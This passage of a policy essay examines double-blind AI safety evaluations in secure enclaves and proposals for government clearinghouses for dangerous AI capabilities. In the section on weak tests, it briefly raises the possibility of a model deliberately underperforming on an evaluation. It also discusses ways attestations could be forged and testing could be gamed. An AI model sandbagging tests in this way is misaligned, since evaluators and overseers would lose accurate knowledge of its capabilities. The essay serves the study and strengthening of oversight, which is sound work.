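The first trials with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them on 27 August. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The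 AVERI test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's parameters, and Google could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff graded the responses themselves, so more than a score left the enclave. Trask and colleagues give neither the scores nor the number of prompts. The trials are therefore evidence that two wary organisations can agree to such a test, but they do not show how safe the model is.

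In March 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality. It sets out aims but reports no results.

### Testing larger models

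Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the model ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and just storing two trillion at one byte each would take at least 25 such GPUs.

Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of under 5% for the slowdown but did not measure it in their own trial. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model on newer chips. It lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight, though poorly configured software could lose 30% to 40%. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured losses of 13% to 27% on another new chip and found that changing one setting recovered over half the loss in one type of workload. Both pairs work for companies in this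 field, so they have an interest in showing that the technology is practical. But even a 27% loss would lengthen a ten-hour test to only about 14 hours. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the bigger burden.

Security across many GPUs is less certain. Yin and Wang found that the attestation for a group of linked GPUs did not yet cover the software that routes data between them. Neither pair measured a model running across several machines, a setup the largest models may need. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

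The trials also used prompts with written answers. For a hacking test like AISI's simulated 32-step attack, the enclave would have to contain or securely connect to a whole simulated network, and the model might work in that network for hours.

### Trust in the chip and its host

An attestation is only as reliable as the secret key that signs it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chip maker's enclaves, users have to trust AMD not to have built back doors into the chip, to keep its root keys safe, and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. They also have to trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. The host is usually the cloud company that the enclave is supposed to keep out.

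Researchers have broken the protections of secure enclaves. In October 2025 academics disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD enclaves that requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker could also undermine Nvidia's protections for GPUs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of enclave chips. Someone who extracts the right key could sign a convincing statement about a test that never took place.

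The need to trust the host was especially awkward in the Gemini trials because Google had built the model under test, owned the data centre, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Some of its code also remained closed to inspection because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues disclose both problems and say that AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement.

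Google had little reason to cheat in a demonstration, but a developer would have more if the result decided whether it could sell its model. In that case, the evaluator should insist on a machine in a building the developer doesn't control. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes recent work on attestations that also identify the machine as a registered one in a secured data centre.

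Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. If three systems each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker could forge all three results is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one system leaks the questions or the model rises from 5% to 14%. The protection against forgery is worth the added risk of a leak when the test questions are harmless, but not when they are about pathogens.

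Arms inspectors have a similar problem, because a country won't let them look inside its nuclear warheads. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge measurement. The owner secretly preloads a detector with the negative of the pattern that neutrons make after passing through a genuine warhead. A matching warhead cancels the negative, so inspectors see a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspectors choose at random which detector goes with a trusted reference warhead and which with the one under test. An owner who doctors a detector has a 50% chance of escaping one round, but only about a 3% chance of escaping five. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and colleagues reported a physical trial that used steel and aluminium cubes instead of a real warhead, and distinguished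 different arrangements of the cubes without revealing them. The idea appeals to inspectors because the detectors need no electronics, where the owner could hide a trick, but an enclave does depend on electronics. The neutron method also shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors still need a reference warhead they believe is real.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

The hash in an attestation identifies one exact set of parameters. A developer could test a cautious version of its model and sell another, and customers couldn't tell from the attestation alone. Asking the model questions doesn't settle it either, because attacking a deployed model can expose safety faults but can't verify which model the company is serving (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026).

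Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service inside an enclave too. That enclave would check the model's hash against a public log of test results, refuse to run a model that didn't match, and sign each answer it gave. Microsoft already offers something close to this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), one Microsoft cloud service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model and its system prompt, and outsiders can verify that policy. Trask and colleagues describe no such link between the Gemini model they tested and the one customers use.

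Developers also update their models often, and any change to the parameters produces a new hash. An outsider could tell that the model had changed but not whether the change mattered, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test or judge the update some other way.

As with hash commitments, a developer could make many attempts and publish only the best one. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading company privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. If it had used an enclave, all 27 signatures would have been genuine. A public log of every run would help, but under the PySyft procedure, whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, perhaps before a bad score leaves the enclave. The log should therefore record each run when it starts.

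### Weak tests and half-hearted attempts

Suppose an enclave gives a model 200 virology questions, with one attempt at each and no tools, and it gets 44 right, or 22%. A skilled team might have gotten 64% from the same model. The attestation for the lower score would still be valid, even if the model had deliberately underperformed, a possibility that Schnabl and colleagues mention but do not address in their system.

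An enclave that releases only a score can make this harder to notice, because the evaluator can't tell whether the model tried the other 156 questions and failed or refused to answer them. The agreed code could count refusals separately, which would reveal almost nothing about the questions or the model. AVERI went further by reading the responses, which gives an evaluator a better chance of spotting a model that isn't trying.

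Good elicitation usually takes many rounds of trying something, reading the results and changing the approach. If both organisations have to approve every change to the code, even half-hour reviews would add 20 hours to a 40-round study. Enclaves therefore suit a fixed set of questions better than the exploratory work that METR's embedded evaluator did at Anthropic.

Like a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation can't show whether the questions measure anything important. A model might score badly on obscure facts about viruses and still greatly help a novice in a laboratory. An expert has to read the questions, decide which abilities they test, and say how hard the evaluator tried to bring them out.

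## Proposals for a government clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A reliable test result is of little use unless it reaches people who can prepare for the danger. The state laws and EU code described earlier don't clearly require a developer to tell officials about an alarming score before releasing a model. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a US government office that would collect such findings and alert those who could respond. They interviewed 66 experts while developing the idea.

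### The 2024 proposal

The proposal covers *dual-use capabilities*, which are abilities of an AI model that could seriously threaten security or public health, though some could also help defenders. It has three roles. Finders, who may be developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government testers, discover the capabilities. The clearinghouse is the coordinator, which receives and sorts the finders' reports. Defenders, such as agencies, AI companies and DNA manufacturers, then act on the reports.

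Congress would require developers of the most advanced models to report the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and anyone else could report voluntarily. The proposal doesn't specify exactly which results should trigger a report. Many of the experts thought existing definitions were too vague, which could lead companies to send the office too many reports to avoid liability, or to stay silent because they weren't sure the law would protect them. O'Brien and colleagues wanted NIST to lead work on common thresholds.

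A report would describe the model, all the relevant tests and their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because thieves might steal them to build a competing model. But if testers found the ability only after fine-tuning the model, leaving out the technique would make it hard for the office to judge how easily somebody else could do the same.

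The office would sort the reports by urgency, adapting a system that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses for software flaws. CISA assigns each flaw to one of four levels, from "Track" to "Act", based on factors such as how easily attackers could automate its use and how much the public would suffer. Each level corresponds to a response officials should take, unlike a severity score out of ten. Terms such as "high" would still need definitions, since one official might use "high" for a capability expected to cause ten deaths and another for one expected to cause 1,000.

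The clearinghouse would then alert a working group with a lead agency for that type of risk.

| Capability | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
| Hacking | CISA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception and political manipulation | CISA |
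| Models acting autonomously | The clearinghouse itself |

The president and the National Security Council would take over if a capability threatened hundreds of lives or more.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each employee would check and pass on about 67 a year.

### One report from discovery to response

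Suppose the system had existed when the developer in the invented uplift study found that 18 of 30 biology graduates passed with its model, compared with 9 of 30 without it.

1. The testers finish the study on 1 March. The developer limits which employees can use the model.
2. The developer reports the result by 4 March. The proposal sets no deadline, but it cites a 72-hour rule for reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The report gives the pass rates, the design of the study and the safeguards, but leaves the participants' plans on the developer's computers.
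3. The clearinghouse confirms that the finding concerns biology. It chooses "Attend", the level below "Act", because the model seems to help novices but the study was small and used a harmless stand-in.
4. HHS convenes disease specialists, experts on weapons of mass destruction from Homeland Security and the Pentagon, and the government's AI testers.
5. The group reads the full study at the developer's offices and repeats it with 300 people. It also asks rival developers to test models of similar size. The larger study confirms the result, and the group raises the level to "Act".
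6. The developer strengthens its protection against theft and restricts the release. DNA manufacturers improve their screening, and health agencies work on vaccines and treatments.
7. The group keeps testing other models to see how soon they catch up.

Defenders have time to prepare only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues assume, in a hypothetical biology scenario, that many more people could build a similar model within 6 to 12 months. Microsoft's DNA-screening study, which included software repairs, took two years from start to publication. A warning on 1 March might therefore come too late for some of the best defences.

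Their cyber scenario is close to what happened with Mythos Preview, but it is too optimistic about repairs. In the scenario, a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into critical infrastructure, and agencies use the model to find and fix the flaws. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. In reality, a comparable open-weight model appeared after about five months, and by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

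### Defence without a fix

The proposal's private reporting is modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. But because a dangerous capability cannot be patched like a software flaw, the report goes to a government, which must organise a defence among companies, laboratories and hospitals that may never have heard of the model.

The proposal also sets no date for publishing the finding, so a capability report could stay secret indefinitely, unlike a software flaw under embargo. Legislators would then have to trust the clearinghouse's account of how serious the threat was and whether anyone responded.

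Capabilities can also grow gradually. If developers had to report any jump of 10 points on a test, a model that gained four points in each of five releases would improve by 20 points without triggering a report. Several of the experts therefore wanted the government to eventually monitor small improvements too.

### What Gold Eagle receives

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The government announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The Treasury houses the programme, and the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA support it. Open-source software providers also take part (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse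 for cyber vulnerabilities* lists the participants).

Gold Eagle handles software flaws. Under the order published by the White House, it is to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. CISA describes it as handling "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports of flaws found with AI's help. Neither the order nor the White House (2026) launch statement mentions reports about what a model can do. A developer whose model could help make a pathogen would have nothing to submit to it. If that model found a flaw in a hospital's software, Gold Eagle could accept a report of the flaw but has no stated role in assessing the model. The order's separate classified review assesses models, but only for hacking ability.

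Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Automated tools and AI help sort them before the centre decides whether to coordinate a disclosure. Dan Lorenc, a software-security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that most people who find vulnerabilities will probably still go straight to the maintainer.

Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, thought Gold Eagle could be valuable if it removed duplicates and false alarms before they reached maintainers. But she said the CERT centre had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also wanted officials to record a baseline for judging whether Gold Eagle had helped, but the launch statement gave no baseline figures. Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI coding-security company, saw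 no need for the programme and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

### The case for a fusion centre

On 15 July, the day after the Gold Eagle announcement, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" that would start with biological risks. Hersman, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, once led the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction.

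She argues that cybersecurity already has many of the channels it needs. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials are practiced at sharing unclassified information about them. Attempts at biological attack are rare, much of what governments know about them is classified, and government and AI companies have no established channel for sharing that information.

This matters for testing as well as emergencies. A developer might spend months checking whether its model helps with one stage of making a weapon, while intelligence agencies know that real groups usually fail at a different stage. The agencies can't see suspicious requests that people send to the developer's model. The 2024 proposal mostly moves findings from developers to defenders, whereas the fusion centre would also send intelligence to developers.

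| | 2024 proposal | Gold Eagle | Fusion centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | Evidence of dangerous capabilities | Software flaws | Capability findings, suspicious activity and classified intelligence |
| From | Developers, by law; others voluntarily | Industry, researchers and government, voluntarily | Developers and government agencies |
| Main recipients | Agencies and other defenders | Software makers, infrastructure operators and agencies | Cleared staff; others get versions with fewer secrets |
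| Biology | Included | Not included | First priority |
| Status | Proposed June 2024 | Launched July 2026 | Proposed July 2026 |

Security clearances would limit the centre's usefulness. Hersman expects only a small group of US citizens to have them, and AI companies employ many foreigners. An engineer designing a safeguard might receive only a brief instruction to test for a certain kind of request, without learning why. The engineer would want to know more, but the instruction could still direct the work to the right problem.

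### Theft of the reports

Moussouris warned that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract criminals and foreign governments. If 1,000 maintainers each hold one secret flaw and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a year, thieves would get an average of 50 flaws a year. Adding a central copy with the same 5% risk would raise the average to about 98, because the maintainers would still hold their own copies. Thieves would also have a one-in-20 chance each year of getting all 1,000 at once.

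Government systems are also vulnerable to breaches. In November 2026 an intruder got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, which O'Brien and colleagues had cited as a precedent for their proposed clearinghouse. Greig (2026) reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that investigators had no evidence of a breach of FinCEN's main databases. Bracken (2026) noted in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches.

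The main reply to the risk of theft is to store less. O'Brien and colleagues would have the clearinghouse collect only what it needs to sort a report. This works better for capabilities than for software flaws, because a maintainer needs the technical details to fix a flaw, whereas a clearinghouse can alert HHS with a pass rate and a summary while the developer keeps the transcripts. The summary would not contain the dangerous help itself, but it would still need protection because a thief could learn from it which company to target next.

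### Reports that bring sanctions

Companies may also keep quiet if a report can be used against them. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) describes a cybersecurity lawyer's warning in July that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse and also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), regulators might eventually mention the programme in their guidance to banks.

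*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of the 2024 proposal, recommended putting the clearinghouse in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. After the department used export controls against Fable 5 in June 2026, a developer might hesitate to send that bureau its worst test results.

A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection from lawsuits and regulatory enforcement. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised companies to check whether the law covered what they gave Gold Eagle, and noted that it would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Hersman would go further, barring officials from using the fusion centre's data to punish companies and protecting those that report in good faith from liability. She points out that sending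 weapons-related findings to the wrong person can break export law, which makes it safer for companies not to report them.

Reporting could still cost a developer money even with immunity from punishment. The system is meant to let the government respond, and O'Brien and colleagues list pausing a model's release among the possible responses. If a delay would cost a developer $50 million, and officials would catch only one in ten developers that hid a result, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $500 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. By comparison, Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for skipping its first audit. Protecting whistleblowers, as O'Brien and colleagues also propose, would make concealment harder, and if officials caught half the offenders, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough.

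I favour mandatory reporting for the few companies with the most advanced models, because under a voluntary system most reports would come from companies that were already careful.

### Findings kept for offensive use

An agency that learns of a new way to break into computers may prefer to use it rather than disclose it. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make this choice for software flaws. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five business days to respond. If the agencies can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides.

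The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage an attack could do. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. The charter says disclosure is usually in the national interest, and the board reconsiders withheld flaws every year. But the charter allows exceptions, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner restricts disclosure.

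Keeping a dangerous capability secret can fail badly. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software which disrupted British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix.

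The June 2026 order doesn't specify whether agencies may exploit a flaw reported to Gold Eagle before the maintainer issues a patch. It directed the Treasury to consult the NSA, which both protects networks and breaks into them, when forming the clearinghouse. An outside finder can prevent an agency from keeping the flaw secret for years by also telling the maintainer and publishing after the embargo, but the agency could still use the flaw for a few weeks.

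The existing process would need changes to handle AI capabilities. Disclosing a flaw means telling the software's maker, but an AI developer usually already knows what its model can do. The board would instead have to decide which rival developers, infrastructure operators and allied governments to warn. An agency that wanted to use the capability for hacking would have a reason to warn fewer of them. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for biology because a treaty bans biological weapons. To handle biological capabilities, however, the board would need to give HHS a permanent seat, which it lacks under the 2017 charter.

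In response, Hersman proposes keeping the fusion centre separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. But she also wants it to draw on the NSA and CIA, whose staff would still know what they had learned at the centre when they returned to their old jobs. A stronger safeguard would be to warn defenders by a fixed date unless the board voted to delay, and to publish the number of delays.

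The present process doesn't go that far. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which they had first submitted in earlier years. It didn't publish how many flaws they kept secret, so outsiders can't tell what share they disclosed.
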